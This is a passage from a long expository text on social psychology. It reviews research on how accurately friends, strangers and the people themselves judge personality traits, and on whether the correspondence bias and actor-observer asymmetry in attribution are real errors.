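Funder's realistic accuracy model, published in 1995, describes four stages needed to judge a trait correctly. Suppose Ben is generous. He must do something generous (relevance), and Dana must be able to observe it (availability). She must then notice it (detection) and interpret it correctly, as generosity rather than an attempt to impress the manager (utilization). A failure at any stage leaves her with the wrong idea of Ben, or with none. If each stage worked four times out of five, independently of the others, all four would succeed only about 41% of the time. Funder concludes in *Wrapping It Up*, W. W. Norton's summary of the same textbook chapter, that judging personality accurately is difficult.

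The model also helps explain why two groups of psychologists reached such different views of everyday judgment. Funder noted that personality psychologists had mostly studied the first two stages, which concern how traits show in behavior, while social psychologists had focused on what observers do with the behavior they see. The viewers whom Gilbert kept busy with a memory task had noticed the woman's anxiety and remembered the topics, but failed at the utilization stage.

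Accuracy depends on the judge, the target (the person being judged), the trait and the information available. Psychologists have looked for good judges since the 1930s without much success, and the target may matter more. In a study of 380 people, Lauren Human and Jeremy Biesanz estimated that accuracy varied about five times as much between targets as between judges. The people others judge most accurately tend to behave consistently, so acquaintances from different parts of their lives describe them similarly.

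Traits differ mainly in how visible they are, and worry is easier to keep private than talkativeness. *Accurate Judgments of Neuroticism at Zero Acquaintance* starts from the hypothesis that strangers judge neuroticism badly because they usually see people in situations where there is nothing to be nervous about. In Funder's model, this would be a failure of relevance, so closer attention by the observer wouldn't help.

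### How close the ratings come

Connelly and Ones combined the results of 263 samples, which included ratings of more than 44,000 people. The table gives the average correlations for a single rater, uncorrected for the unreliability of the ratings. Emotional stability is the opposite of neuroticism.

| Trait | Family member and self | Friend and self | Work colleague and self | Stranger and self | Two friends | Two strangers |
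|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | .48 | .40 | .24 | .22 | .46 | .40 |
| Conscientiousness | .42 | .38 | .18 | .13 | .37 | .28 |
| Openness | .43 | .37 | .20 | .12 | .43 | .30 |
| Emotional stability | .43 | .33 | .14 | .08 | .38 | .23 |
| Agreeableness | .37 | .29 | .23 | .09 | .34 | .27 |

Funder and Ozer call a correlation of .30 large. Family members' ratings correlate at least that well with self-ratings on every trait, and friends' ratings do so on all but agreeableness, where they fall just short. Of 100 people whose friend considers them more outgoing than most, about 63 would say the same of themselves. When a stranger considers people more agreeable than most, the figure is about 53, barely better than chance. However, every correlation with self-ratings in the table is below .50, so by Cronbach's arithmetic, a friend whose ratings varied as much as people really do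 would make larger errors, on average, than someone who rated everybody as typical. Friends know something about how people differ, but they would do better to keep their judgments moderate.

Closeness seems to matter more than time spent together. Colleagues may see each other forty hours a week, yet their ratings of conscientiousness match self-ratings only slightly better than strangers' ratings do. Parents have known the person being rated longest, but their ratings correlate with self-ratings at .28 to .36, about the same as friends' ratings and below the .40 to .50 for spouses. Connelly and Ones suggest that parents may see their children too favorably, or may still be describing them as they remember them from childhood.

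Seeing someone at home may make up for a lack of closeness. Connelly and Ones describe a study by Kurtz and Sherker of roommates who had never met before moving in together. After two weeks, the roommates' ratings of each other agreed with self-ratings about as well as colleagues' ratings usually do, and better on conscientiousness. After fifteen weeks, they agreed about as well as ratings by friends or family. How well the roommates got along made no difference to the agreement.

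Funder expected people to judge agreeableness poorly because others hide their disagreeable behavior. Connelly and Ones tested this by estimating how well self-ratings would match the combined ratings of a very large number of observers, whose individual quirks would cancel out. The estimate was .71 for agreeableness and between .72 and .82 for the other traits, so observers seem to have nearly as much evidence of agreeableness as of other traits. But each observer interprets that evidence differently, perhaps because people tend to see those they like as agreeable.

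An estimate of .71 or more is impressive, but no actual friend judges that well. If two raters' judgments correlate *r*, the reliability of the average of *k* raters is

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

If two raters' judgments correlate at .45, about the level for two friends rating extraversion, the average of five raters has a reliability of .80. At a more typical correlation of .30, it takes ten raters. By averaging the opinions of ten people who know an applicant well, an employer could learn a good deal about the applicant's character. One reference letter is much weaker evidence, as are most everyday judgments, which also come from one person.

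### At first sight

Strangers agree with one another far more than they agree with the person they are rating. For emotional stability, two strangers' ratings correlate .23 with each other, but a stranger's rating correlates only .08 with the self-rating. Shared stereotypes are one likely reason. If two observers both believe that people with loud voices are confident, they will both rate a loud stranger as confident, even if that stranger is frightened. The strangers in these studies have also usually watched the person in the same few situations, so untypical behavior can mislead both in the same way.

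Melinda Blackman and Funder showed in 1998 how judgments of character change as observers see more. Their judges watched between one and six five-minute videotaped conversations, then described one of the people in them. The judges' agreement with one another hardly changed, from .24 after five minutes to .26 after thirty, while their agreement with the person's self-description rose from .21 to .27. Funder interprets this to mean that the judges began with the same stereotypes and gradually replaced them with what they saw. The improvement is modest, and half an hour of conversation is still very little. But the study is good evidence that agreement among observers can come before accuracy, so agreement is a poor test of whether first impressions are accurate.

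Strangers do get some things right. The W. W. Norton chapter describes a 1966 experiment in which students sat in small groups for fifteen minutes without speaking. Their ratings of one another's extraversion, conscientiousness and openness were more accurate than one might expect, with correlations above .30. Connelly and Ones report considerably lower averages for strangers, perhaps partly because they adjusted every figure to a single rater. In another study, people judged extraversion, conscientiousness and intelligence with some accuracy after five seconds of observation, but they needed at least several minutes to judge neuroticism, openness and agreeableness.

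The kind of information strangers get also affects how well they agree. Connelly and Ones found the highest agreement when observers could both see and hear someone behaving naturally. Observers agreed relatively well about a person's openness after looking around the person's living space or listening to the person's ten favorite songs. Strangers who had only read something the person wrote, or chatted online, agreed very little. The correlations were between .09 and .23, though only three or four samples support those figures.

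### What friends know that the person doesn't

When a friend's rating and a self-rating differ, comparing them can't show which is right. Vazire (2010), in *Who Knows What About a Person?*, compared both with what people did. Her self–other knowledge asymmetry model predicts that people judge themselves more accurately than others do on traits that others can't easily observe, such as neuroticism, and less accurately on traits that are highly desirable or undesirable, such as intelligence.

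To test this, Vazire collected ratings of 165 volunteers from the volunteers themselves, their friends, and strangers they met in the study. Washington University in St. Louis' *Others may know us better than we know ourselves, study finds* (2010) reports that the volunteers took an IQ test, joined a leaderless group discussion so that Vazire could see who took charge, and gave a two-minute speech about what they liked and disliked about their bodies. They gave the speech in a cramped room, on camera, to experimenters trained to look stern.

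The volunteers were the best judges of their own anxiety, and their friends were the best judges of their intelligence and creativity. For extraversion, the volunteers, their friends and the strangers did about equally well. Vazire thinks people can hide anxiety from their friends but not from themselves, whereas they have too much at stake to judge their own intelligence calmly. In an article for the Association for Psychological Science, she writes that some people overestimated themselves on traits like intelligence and others underestimated themselves, so their self-ratings had almost no relation to the truth.

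If people can't judge their own desirable traits, the low agreement between self-ratings and friends' ratings of agreeableness may come from errors in the self-ratings. But two friends also agree less about agreeableness than about any other trait in Connelly and Ones's results, which suggests that friends' ratings contain errors too.

Acquaintances also do well in other comparisons with actual behavior. In a 1996 study by Kolar and colleagues, which Funder recounts in W. W. Norton's *Accurate Self-Knowledge*, acquaintances predicted people's laboratory behavior, such as how assertive and talkative they were, better than the people themselves did in nearly every comparison. Vazire and Mehl, in *Knowing Me, Knowing You*, found that people close to someone predicted that person's everyday behavior about as well as the person did. Beer and Vazire (2017), in *Evaluating the predictive validity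 of personality trait judgments*, tested the asymmetry model further by recording 87 people over two days and found modest effects.

Friends are lenient, but they can still rank people accurately. Vazire reports that people's friends and family often rated them more favorably than they rated themselves, and still gave the most intelligent people the highest ratings for intelligence. If all friends added two points to every rating, the correlations between their ratings and people's actual traits would stay the same. Leniency is a problem when some friends are more lenient than others and someone has to compare their ratings, as an employer does when two applicants both have glowing letters.

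Parents may be the least reliable raters. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Who knows you best?*, Vazire calls their ratings "useless" and says her team has mostly stopped collecting them. That seems too harsh for the Big Five, since Connelly and Ones found that parents' ratings agreed with self-ratings about as well as friends' ratings did. Her criticism may apply better to traits parents are tempted to boast about, such as brilliance and beauty.

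### Grades, jobs and length of life

Other people's ratings can also predict how someone does at school and at work. Connelly and Ones found that a single rating of conscientiousness by someone else had an average correlation of .37 with grades. For self-ratings, the correlation was .23 in one earlier meta-analysis and .17 in another. For job performance, the correlations were .23 for another person's rating and .12 for a self-rating. Connelly and Ones left out cases in which the same supervisor had rated both the employee's personality and work, since a supervisor who likes someone may praise both.

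The figures for other people's ratings come from only nine samples for grades and seven for jobs, and the self-ratings mostly come from different studies. The raters also tended to know the person from the setting where performance was measured. A colleague's rating of conscientiousness may describe how someone works, which would naturally predict job performance. Brian Connelly and Ute Hülsheger examined this in *A narrower scope or a clearer lens for personality?*, using 291 raters of 97 people. Ratings by acquaintances who knew someone only outside work still predicted performance better than the person's own ratings did. In a 2011 meta-analysis, *Validity of Observer Ratings of the Five-Factor Model of Personality Traits*, Oh, Wang and Mount also found that observers' ratings predicted job performance better than self-ratings did.

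Some successful predictions may rest on a misjudged trait. Other people's ratings of students' extraversion correlated .32 with grades on average, though students' own ratings had almost no correlation. The high correlations came from school principals, references and interviewers. Ratings by friends and classmates predicted grades much less well, and sometimes correlated negatively with them. Connelly and Ones suspect that ambitious students make a point of being lively with the principal, who then mistakes their diligence for sociability.

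The longest-running test began between 1935 and 1938, when researchers recruited 600 people in their mid-twenties and had friends rate their personalities. Some 75 years later, Joshua Jackson and colleagues (2015), in *Your Friends Know How Long You Will Live*, compared the ratings with how long the participants had lived. According to Fox News' *Want to know how long you'll live?* (2015), men whose friends considered them the most conscientious had a risk of death 30% lower than average, and women whose friends considered them the most emotionally stable and agreeable had a risk 15% lower. Jackson expects a modern sample would show fewer differences between the sexes, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Friends’ Personality Insights May Predict Your Longevity*.

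Friends' ratings predicted participants' lifespans better than the participants' own ratings did. Pacific Standard's *Your Friends Sort of Know When You’ll Die* attributes most of this advantage to averaging, since the average of several friends' opinions is more reliable than a single self-rating. The result therefore doesn't show that any one friend knew a participant better than the participant did.

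Length of life is a more independent check on friends' ratings than self-ratings are. A friend and a participant might have agreed on a flattering story about the participant's character, but their agreement could not have made the participant live longer. Researchers still can't tell from length of life why the friends were right. A man who seemed careless to his friends in 1936 because he was out of work or already ill might have died early for the same reason.

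## Whether inferring a trait from constrained behavior is a mistake

Researchers have checked friends' ratings against grades, job performance and lifespan. Jones and Harris couldn't check their readers' judgments that way, because the writers of the Castro essays didn't exist. Instead, they compared the judgments with how a rational reader should respond. They reasoned that if someone else chose the writer's side, the essay is no evidence of the writer's opinion, and the reader should ignore it. That argument holds only under conditions that assigned essays may not meet.

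### What an assigned essay is worth

Suppose a teacher tells 200 students to write in favor of Castro. Half of them support him and half oppose him. Of the 100 supporters, 95 write the essay, as do 70 of the 100 opponents. The other 30 opponents hand in something else or nothing. Supporters wrote 95 of the 165 pro-Castro essays, or about 58%.

Bayes' rule gives the same answer in a general form. Let S mean that the writer supports Castro, O that the writer opposes him, and E that the writer produced the essay. Then

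*P*(S | E) = *P*(E | S) *P*(S) / [*P*(E | S) *P*(S) + *P*(E | O) *P*(O)]

where the vertical bar means "given." With these numbers, the result is 0.95 × 0.5 / (0.95 × 0.5 + 0.70 × 0.5), or 0.58. So the essay should raise a reader's estimate that the writer supports Castro from 50% to 58%.

The quality of the essay is also evidence. Suppose 60% of the complying supporters write a strong essay, but 40% of the complying opponents do. Supporters then write 57 of the 85 strong essays, so a strong essay raises the estimate to 67%. They write 38 of the 80 weak ones, so a weak essay lowers the estimate to 47.5%, even though the essay argues for Castro.

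Some inference from an assigned essay is therefore rational, but readers don't necessarily infer the right amount. If the students had been free to choose, and 95% of each group had written what they believed, a pro-Castro essay would have raised the estimate from 50% to 95%. A perfect reasoner who then learned that the teacher had chosen the side would lower the estimate to 58%, most of the way back to 50%. Jones and Harris's readers went only about halfway back. In this example, that would be right if only about 36% of opponents complied. The comparison is rough because Jones and Harris asked how favorable the writer was to Castro, not how likely he was to be a supporter.

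*Determining the Internal Consistency of Attitude Attributions* (Jennings, 2010) works out when a reader should ignore the essay completely when judging the writer's opinion. The person assigning sides must have ignored the writers' opinions, and supporters and opponents must be equally likely to write the essay. Total obedience would meet the second condition, but so would 80% compliance in both groups.

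Readers of the debate version had some reason to doubt the first condition, because an adviser might give the pro-Castro side to someone who could argue it with conviction. If 60% of the debaters given that side supported Castro, a reader should start at 60%, and the same compliance rates would raise the estimate to 67%.

### How much to discount

In 1995 Michael Morris and Richard Larrick turned Kelley's discounting principle into a calculation. *When One Model Casts Doubt on Another* (Khemlani and Oppenheimer, 2010) explains that the right amount of discounting depends on four things, including how common the attitude is to begin with. A reader who fully discounts an essay as evidence of the writer's attitude should return to that figure, not to zero. If nine students in ten like seatbelts, the writer of an assigned essay praising seatbelts probably likes them too.

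Another factor is how reliably each cause produces the act, which Morris and Larrick call sufficiency. If the instruction always produces the essay, the reader learns nothing about the writer's opinion from the essay. It also matters whether the causes tend to occur together, as they would if the adviser chose debaters by their opinions. The last factor is the number of possible causes. An act that could have many causes is weak evidence for any one of them, so a reader who learns that another was present has less to revise. Gilbert and Malone's rule is that an observer should infer nothing about a person's character from behavior the situation was enough to produce. This is correct when the situation is fully sufficient and unrelated to the person's character.

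Morris and Larrick also repeated the Castro study and asked readers to estimate probabilities, such as how likely an opponent of Castro was to write a favorable essay when told to. On average, the readers expected 85% of writers to comply. Their conclusions about the writer were consistent with their estimates.

Forsyth (2004), in *Inferences about Actions Performed in Constraining Contexts*, ran a similar test with 221 students, who estimated how many students favored or opposed seatbelts and then read an essay on the subject. Among those who learned that the writer had been assigned a side, an essay praising seatbelts raised the average estimated probability that the writer favored them only from 60% to 66.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. An essay attacking seatbelts raised the average estimated probability that the writer opposed them from 26% to 54%. Across all the students,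 including those who read freely chosen essays, the ratings correlated .58 with those Bayes' rule predicted from each student's own estimates.

But those estimates look strange. Forsyth probably used natural logarithms, and if so, readers of the assigned attack thought an opponent of seatbelts was nearly seven times as likely as a supporter to write it. The corresponding ratio in the Castro example above is 1.4. Forsyth had asked how likely people with each attitude were to write such an essay, and the students may have answered as if nobody had assigned it. They also gave these estimates after reading the essay, so they could have adjusted them to fit an impression they had already formed.

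Researchers still disagree about whether people usually discount too little, too much or the right amount. Khemlani and Oppenheimer cite a 1998 review by John McClure, which found that people discount less often than psychologists had assumed. Part of the problem was that the answer scale had "person" at one end and "situation" at the other, so nobody could give more weight to one without giving less to the other.

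### Situations that leave some choice

Walker, Smith and Vul (2022) offer the most ambitious defense of the readers in *Reconsidering the “Bias” in “The Correspondence Bias”*. They argue that psychologists have judged people by the wrong standard, one suited to causes that always produce their effects. An earlier version, *The “Fundamental Attribution Error” is rational in an uncertain world* (Walker, Smith and Vul, 2015), gives the example of a phone that won't charge. If the outlet is dead, there is no longer any reason to think the phone is broken. Instructions to people rarely have such a certain effect, because some people refuse, and they tend to be the ones who disagree.

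Their model treats the probability *a* of an act as the joint result of *s*, the pressure of the situation, and *d*, the person's own disposition:

log[*a* / (1 − *a*)] = *s* + *d*

Suppose a typical museum visitor has a 73% chance of leaving a donation when nobody is watching, which corresponds to a *d* of 1. If the chance rises to 92% when an attendant watches, the attendant's presence has an *s* of about 1.5. An observer who sees a donation can use Bayes' rule to estimate how generous the visitor is. The stronger the pressure to give, the less the observer should infer from the donation, but the observer should infer nothing only if practically everyone would have given.

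For the Castro experiment, Walker and colleagues assumed that 88% of people with no opinion would write the essay they were assigned. On Jones and Harris's scale, their model implies a gap of about 25 points between the two assigned essays and about 40 between the two chosen ones. The actual gaps in the exam version were 21 and 42, so the model fits well.

The model's fit depends on how widely attitudes vary, which nobody measured in 1967. In the model they vary so much that someone who opposes Castro by one standard deviation would write a favorable essay only 38% of the time. Compliance across all students would be about 75%, lower than Morris and Larrick's readers expected. Walker and colleagues point out that only about 67% complied when Steven Sherman asked students to write an essay supporting a controversial school policy. But Gilbert and Malone write that almost everyone complies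 in such experiments. The compliance rate must depend on the request, since a student who ignores an exam question loses marks.

Two other findings support the model better, because the usual account of the bias doesn't predict them. In a 1971 experiment by Jones and others, readers saw strong or weak essays about legalizing marijuana. When readers thought the experimenter had assigned the side, they took a weak essay for legalization as a sign that the writer was against it, and the reverse. Jennings explains this by assuming that a writer under pressure produces something between the writer's own view and the one requested:

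expected position = *a*(1 − *s*) + *ps*

Here *a* is the writer's attitude, *p* is the requested position, and *s* runs from 0 for no pressure to 1 for irresistible pressure. If an opponent with an attitude of −2 has to argue for a position of +2 under a pressure of 0.5, the essay should be neutral. A lukewarm essay written under strong pressure therefore suggests that the writer's own opinion weakened it. Employers read lukewarm reference letters similarly. Readers of the hedged Castro speech, however, largely failed to draw this inference.

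The other finding comes from a 1982 study in which George Quattrone reversed the usual question. He told readers what an essay's writer thought about marijuana and asked how much the experimental setting had pressured the writer. Readers inferred some pressure toward the essay's position even when the writer already held it. People who always favored dispositions over situations wouldn't do this. In the model, readers make this inference with the same calculation they use to infer an attitude, but with the roles of *s* and *d* exchanged.

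Walker and colleagues only reanalyzed old studies, but two of the researchers had already tested the idea. *Blame the Player and the Game* (Walker and Vul, 2021) asked people to judge a person tossing a coin into a container. One group estimated how many people would succeed from five feet away, with targets as different as a shot glass and a children's pool. Another group saw whether someone had succeeded and judged that person's skill. The second group's judgments fitted predictions based on the first group's estimates, and attributions to skill and to difficulty were roughly symmetrical. This is good evidence that people can weigh a person against a situation sensibly, at least when the situation is as familiar and visible as the size of a bucket. It may not extend to situations that are unfamiliar and hard to see, such as pressure to obey an experimenter.

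### Errors and mistakes

A judgment that is wrong by the experimenter's rules can also come from a habit that works well elsewhere. In *Errors and Mistakes*, Funder (1987) calls a judgment an error if it departs from a model of how people should judge a laboratory stimulus, and a mistake if it is wrong about the real world. Comparing a judgment with the model is therefore not enough to show that it is a mistake.

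Funder's main example is a visual illusion. Two lines of equal length lie across a pair of rails that converge toward the top of the page, and the upper line looks longer. This is an error about the lines on the page, but if the picture showed a real railroad, the upper line would be farther away and therefore longer. Vision researchers treat the illusion as a clue to how people judge size correctly, and Funder suggests that anyone who trained themselves out of it would start walking into walls.

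He thinks the Castro readers may have been doing something equally sensible. In ordinary conversation, people give each other information because it is relevant, and they don't ask questions the listener can't answer. An experimenter who hands over an essay and asks for the writer's true opinion implies that the essay will help.

The quiz game is harder to defend this way, and Funder concedes that the participants had no valid reason to think the questioner more knowledgeable. He argues that their rule is still a good one, because people who perform better usually are more able. In a study he ran with Jack Block, the 14-year-old boys least prone to the quiz effect were also, according to independent descriptions, the least socially competent and well adjusted. Perhaps they had failed to connect performance with ability, rather than seen through the game. Funder also cites studies in which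 training raters to avoid standard judgment errors left their accuracy unchanged or made it worse.

Funder's distinction limits what the classic experiments can prove, but it doesn't show that people's judgments are right outside the laboratory. For example, trusting performance helps an employer compare applicants who all take the same test, but it misleads the employer if one of the applicants wrote the questions.

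### Sound reasoning from false beliefs

A reader can reason correctly from a false belief and still reach the wrong conclusion. Sherman's students underestimated how readily they would write against their own opinions. A reader who made the same mistake about the writer, and expected only a quarter of opponents to comply, would calculate a 79% probability that the writer supports Castro. With the compliance rates in the example, the correct probability is 58%.

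Walker and colleagues acknowledge that their model would just restate the bias in Bayesian terms if it worked only by assuming that people underrate situations. They think Quattrone's result rules out this assumption, because people who underrated situations shouldn't infer extra pressure. But the result shows only that people don't underrate every situation, and they could still underrate a teacher's instructions.

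*Neglect of Alternative Causes in Predictive but Not Diagnostic Reasoning* suggests how people might reason sensibly and still hold false beliefs. In three studies, one with medical professionals, people overlooked alternative causes when predicting an effect from a cause, but not when inferring a cause from an effect. Inferring a writer's beliefs from an essay is reasoning from effect to cause. But when people estimate whether an opponent of Castro would write the essay, they are predicting an effect, and might well overlook the teacher as an alternative cause.

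Jennings also cites evidence that the readers' conclusions about real people are wrong. Researchers had participants write essays under instruction and showed the essays to readers, who attributed attitudes closer to the essays than to the writers' stated beliefs. This is suggestive, but even a perfect reader would have only the essay to go on. The better test is whether readers infer a larger average difference between the two groups of writers than there really is.

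### When only the observer changes

False beliefs can't explain why distraction changes people's answers. In Gilbert's abortion experiment, listeners who expected to give a speech saw nearly twice as large a gap between the two speakers as listeners who didn't. Both groups heard the same speeches and had the same information about who had chosen each speaker's side, so at least one group must have drawn the wrong conclusion. Funder's point about conversation can't explain the difference either, since the experimenter had given both groups the same hints about what was relevant.

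Walker and colleagues leave such studies aside, arguing that they take the bias for granted and aren't evidence of it. This is partly fair. The undistracted listeners may have been right, in which case the experiment shows only that busy people judge badly. But people are often busy when they judge one another, and a customer with a crying child is unlikely to stop and estimate how many cashiers would be curt when facing a long line.

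The order of information shouldn't matter to a perfect reasoner either, yet viewers of Snyder and Frankel's silent film judged the woman's character differently depending on whether they learned the embarrassing topic before or after watching. Walker and colleagues suggest that people reasonably use the topic to interpret ambiguous gestures. That explains why viewers would think she was nervous during the interview, but not why they would attribute the nervousness to her character, since the topic that led them to see it also accounts for it.

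The quiz game assigned roles at random, so the role itself was no evidence of knowledge, whereas a debate adviser might choose sides to suit the speakers. The onlookers could still learn a little from how hard the questions were and how many the contestant missed. But they couldn't conclude much without knowing how other pairs had done, and most questioners can stump most contestants. Walker and colleagues don't model the game, because it involves two people's behavior at once.

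| Finding | Sound reasoning about situations that leave some choice | A false belief that situations are weak | Too little correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned essays influence readers | Explains it | Explains it | Explains it |
| Weak assigned essays suggest the opposite opinion | Explains it | Explains it if readers still expect some effort | Doesn't explain it |
| Readers infer pressure even when they know the writer's opinion | Explains it | Doesn't explain it | Explains it, if people correct for whichever cause they weren't asked about |
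| Busy observers allow less for the situation | Doesn't explain it | Doesn't explain it | Explains it |
| Onlookers think the questioner knows more | Doubtful | Explains it | Explains it |

### An experiment that would separate them

To separate these explanations, a researcher could ask several hundred students for their views on some issue, randomly assign each a side to defend in an essay, and record who refused. She would then give the essays to readers who had never met the students. The correct answer for these readers would be the actual difference in average opinion between the students who wrote for and those who wrote against. If nearly everyone complied, this difference would be close to zero.

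Before reading, half of the readers would learn what proportion of supporters and of opponents had complied. Half of those told the rates and half of those not told would also have to remember a string of digits. If people reason soundly from true beliefs, readers without the digits would infer about the right difference, whether or not they knew the compliance rates. If false beliefs are the problem, learning the rates would bring their judgments close to the correct answer. If the problem is too little correction, readers remembering digits would still infer too large a difference even when they knew the rates.

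The researcher would also have to address Funder's objection about conversation. She could tell readers that a computer had picked the materials, that some might be useless, and that "I can't tell" was an acceptable answer.

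## Whether people neglect situations when they explain behavior

In assigned-essay experiments, the experimenter asks readers what the writer believes. In daily life people more often ask why someone did something, and they can answer however they like. The fundamental attribution error is partly the claim that people habitually answer by naming traits and neglecting situations. Psychologists have tested this claim by comparing how people explain their own behavior and other people's, and how people in different countries explain the same events.

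### Actors and observers

Jones and Nisbett proposed that people explain their own actions by the situation and other people's by traits. Such a habit should be easy to detect, and for decades psychologists wrote as if they had detected it. Jones called this actor-observer asymmetry "robust and quite general" in 1976, and David Watson judged it "firmly established" in a 1982 review.

In 2006 Bertram Malle pooled 173 studies from 113 articles. Malle, Knobe and Nelson report in *Actor–Observer Asymmetries in Explanations of Behavior* that the average difference between actors and observers (*d*) was between −0.015 and 0.095, depending on the statistical model and how answers were scored. Correcting for publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results, brought the average to zero. Even at the top of that range, the average observer would favor traits more than about 54% of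 actors do, when 50% would mean no difference. Psychologists had kept citing a handful of studies that found the difference, while many that found none, or the reverse, never reached the textbooks.

The asymmetry did appear under some conditions. It held for bad events and reversed for good ones, as one would expect if people like to take credit and avoid blame. It also held when the event was hypothetical or when the researchers portrayed the actor as highly unusual. In 20 studies that let people answer in their own words, the average *d* was 0.32. Böhm and Pfister's students named dispositions about twice as often for other people as for themselves. That result fits the pattern, since they were answering in their own words about imagined scenes.

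Among the free-answer studies, the ten that looked only at people explaining the behavior of someone close to them had an average *d* of 0.42. Jones and Nisbett had expected the opposite. They imagined someone who explodes at a small insult because it is the latest in a long series. A stranger would see an irritable person, but someone who knew about the earlier insults should see the provocation. However, Knobe and Malle cite a 1983 study by Sarah Hampson in which people used traits more to describe those they knew better. A husband may readily name his wife's traits because he has had years to learn them. If so, his explanations could be both more dispositional and more accurate than a stranger's.

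The near-zero average is strong evidence against a general asymmetry but only weak evidence against correspondence bias. If a customer and a cashier overrated the cashier's character by the same amount as a cause of her curtness, the difference between them would be zero. This would not have surprised Ross, who thought people also overlook the pressures on their own behavior.

Explaining an act is also different from inferring a trait from it, though psychologists call both "attribution," as *Attributions as behavior explanations* points out. Jones and Harris asked readers what the writer thought of Castro, not why he had written the essay. A reader could have explained the essay by the exam instructions and still have guessed that the writer somewhat favored Castro.

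### Beliefs and desires

Malle thinks the studies found so little because they sorted explanations into the wrong categories. In *Folk Theory of Mind*, Malle (2005) says that people first consider whether a behavior was intentional. They consider it intentional only if they think the person wanted an outcome, believed the act would bring it about, formed an intention, had the necessary skill, and knew what he or she was doing. Because skill is required, when a man tries to make a flipped penny land heads and it does, people say he did it intentionally only if they have evidence that he had learned how.

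People explain unintentional behavior by its causes, and here the old categories work fairly well. A cashier may drop a jar because she is clumsy or because the jar is wet. For intentional acts, Malle distinguishes three kinds of explanation:

- Reasons are the beliefs and desires the person acted on. She kept silent because she wanted to clear the line.
- The causal history of those reasons is whatever led up to them, including upbringing, culture, mood and traits. She kept silent because she is rude.
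- Enabling factors are what made the act possible. She cleared the line in five minutes because she has had ten years of practice.

Malle (1997), in *People's Folk Theory of Behavior*, describes a test of the basic division. One group of students rated how intentional 20 behaviors were, and another group explained them. The ratings predicted whether the second group would give reasons or causes almost perfectly, with a correlation of .93. (Correlations between group results are usually much higher than correlations between individuals, so this one isn't comparable with those for friends' ratings.)

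By Malle's estimate, reasons make up about 80% of explanations of intentional acts, and only about a fifth of causal histories mention a trait. Even if all the remaining explanations were causal histories, traits would account for only about 4% of the total. Malle and colleagues found a higher share when they asked 139 students to recall the last time they had tried to explain their own behavior and someone else's. About one explanation in seven cited a trait, although 87 of the students cited none. The students' explanations covered unintentional behavior too, and included more causal histories than people had given in earlier studies.

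In the same study, actors gave more reasons and fewer causal histories than observers, with a *d* of 0.61. The difference for traits was only 0.13, which chance could easily produce. Knobe and Malle report that, across six such studies, actors gave about one and a half times as many reasons as observers and about half as many causal histories. Observers mentioned more traits, but only because they gave more causal histories of every kind.

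People could show this pattern because they lack information, even if they have no particular preference for explaining behavior by traits. Suppose Phil washes the dishes after a party. A friend who knows that he wanted a clean kitchen in the morning will probably give that as the reason. A guest who doesn't know this may say that Phil is a neurotic cleaner, or that his parents brought him up that way. The guest relies on general knowledge about Phil because he doesn't know what Phil was thinking.

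Researchers who think the bias is real can reply that people don't mention every trait they infer, especially if they infer many of them spontaneously. The evidence for Malle's view also comes largely from ordinary behavior. In *Grasping for Traits or Reasons?*, Korman and Malle (2016) acknowledge that social convention supplies the reason for such behavior. People don't need a trait to explain why a man pays a cashier for bread, but they might if he handed her a thousand dollars and left without the bread. Korman and Malle also consider the opposing evidence limited, because trait researchers have mostly studied which traits people ascribe to someone, not how they explain that person's behavior.

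### How wording misleads a count

Knobe and Malle argue that sorting explanations by their wording can create the appearance of an actor-observer asymmetry where none exists. For example, a woman who takes an umbrella to work might explain, "It's going to rain." A colleague who hasn't seen the forecast might say, "She thinks it's going to rain." They agree about why she took it, but a researcher who goes by the wording will count her explanation as situational, because it mentions only the weather, and his as personal, because it mentions her belief. In Knobe and Malle's studies, actors stated about twice as many beliefs as observers did without a verb such as "thought," but about the same number with one.

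A verb such as "thinks" mostly conveys the speaker's own view of the belief. Malle had students read about a party at which someone asks Jerry why his girlfriend refused dessert. In one version he answers, "She's been gaining weight," and in the other, "She thinks she's been gaining weight." Students rated Jerry much happier with her weight when he included "she thinks" (5.4 versus 2.6), although both answers give her the same reason for refusing.

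The same problem arises with explanations of the cashier's silence:

| Explanation | Category suggested by the wording | Category in Malle's theory |
|---|---|---|
| "There was a line." | Situation | Reason |
| "She thought there was a line." | Person | The same reason |
| "Everyone who works there gets like that." | Situation | Causal history |
| "She's rude." | Person | Causal history, citing a trait |

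Even a correct count of trait explanations can mislead if it combines intentional and unintentional behavior. Suppose traits make up 30% of actors' explanations of intentional acts and 25% of observers', and 10% of both groups' explanations of unintentional behavior. If actors explain 20 intentional acts and 80 unintentional ones, they name 6 + 8 = 14 traits. If observers explain 80 intentional acts and 20 unintentional ones, they name 20 + 2 = 22. Observers name more traits in total, even though they name them at a lower rate for intentional acts and at the same rate for unintentional ones. Malle and colleagues found this pattern in one of their studies. Observers cited fewer traits than actors for intentional acts (*d* = −0.45) and about as many for unintentional behavior, but a simple total would have shown them citing slightly more.

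These are serious problems for studies that count explanations, but they don't affect the Castro experiment or the quiz game, in which people gave their judgments as numbers and nobody had to interpret their wording.

### Traits and situations in different cultures

Comparisons between countries provide better evidence that some people attribute behavior to dispositions more than others do. In a study published in 1984, Joan Miller compared how Americans and Hindus in India explained other people's behavior. Macmillan's *Cultural difference in making attributions*, a textbook figure based on her data, shows that dispositions made up a larger share of the Americans' explanations, and that the gap was wider among adults than among children. This suggests that people learn the preference as they grow up.

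The share is the number of explanations citing the person divided by the number citing either the person or the situation, so it leaves out all other explanations. Someone who cites two traits, two situations and sixteen other things gets the same score, 50%, as someone who cites ten traits and ten situations. Miller's result shows whether each group cited the person or the situation more, but not how often either group cited traits.

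Michael Morris and Kaiping Peng reported three more comparisons in *Culture and Cause* (1994). American and Chinese students differed in how they saw the causes of social events but not of physical ones. English-language newspapers explained certain crimes more by the criminal's disposition and less by the situation than Chinese-language newspapers did. In a survey about recent murders, Chinese and American respondents also differed on whether a change in the situation might have prevented the killings.

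*Not That Important Why You Did It* (Park, Vepachedu and colleagues, 2025) cites similar results from sports reporting in the United States and Hong Kong. It also describes experiments on people familiar with both Chinese and American culture, in which those reminded of Chinese culture gave more situational explanations than those reminded of American culture. The experiments are useful evidence because they compared similar people given different reminders, whereas newspapers in two countries differ in many ways besides their readers' theories of behavior.

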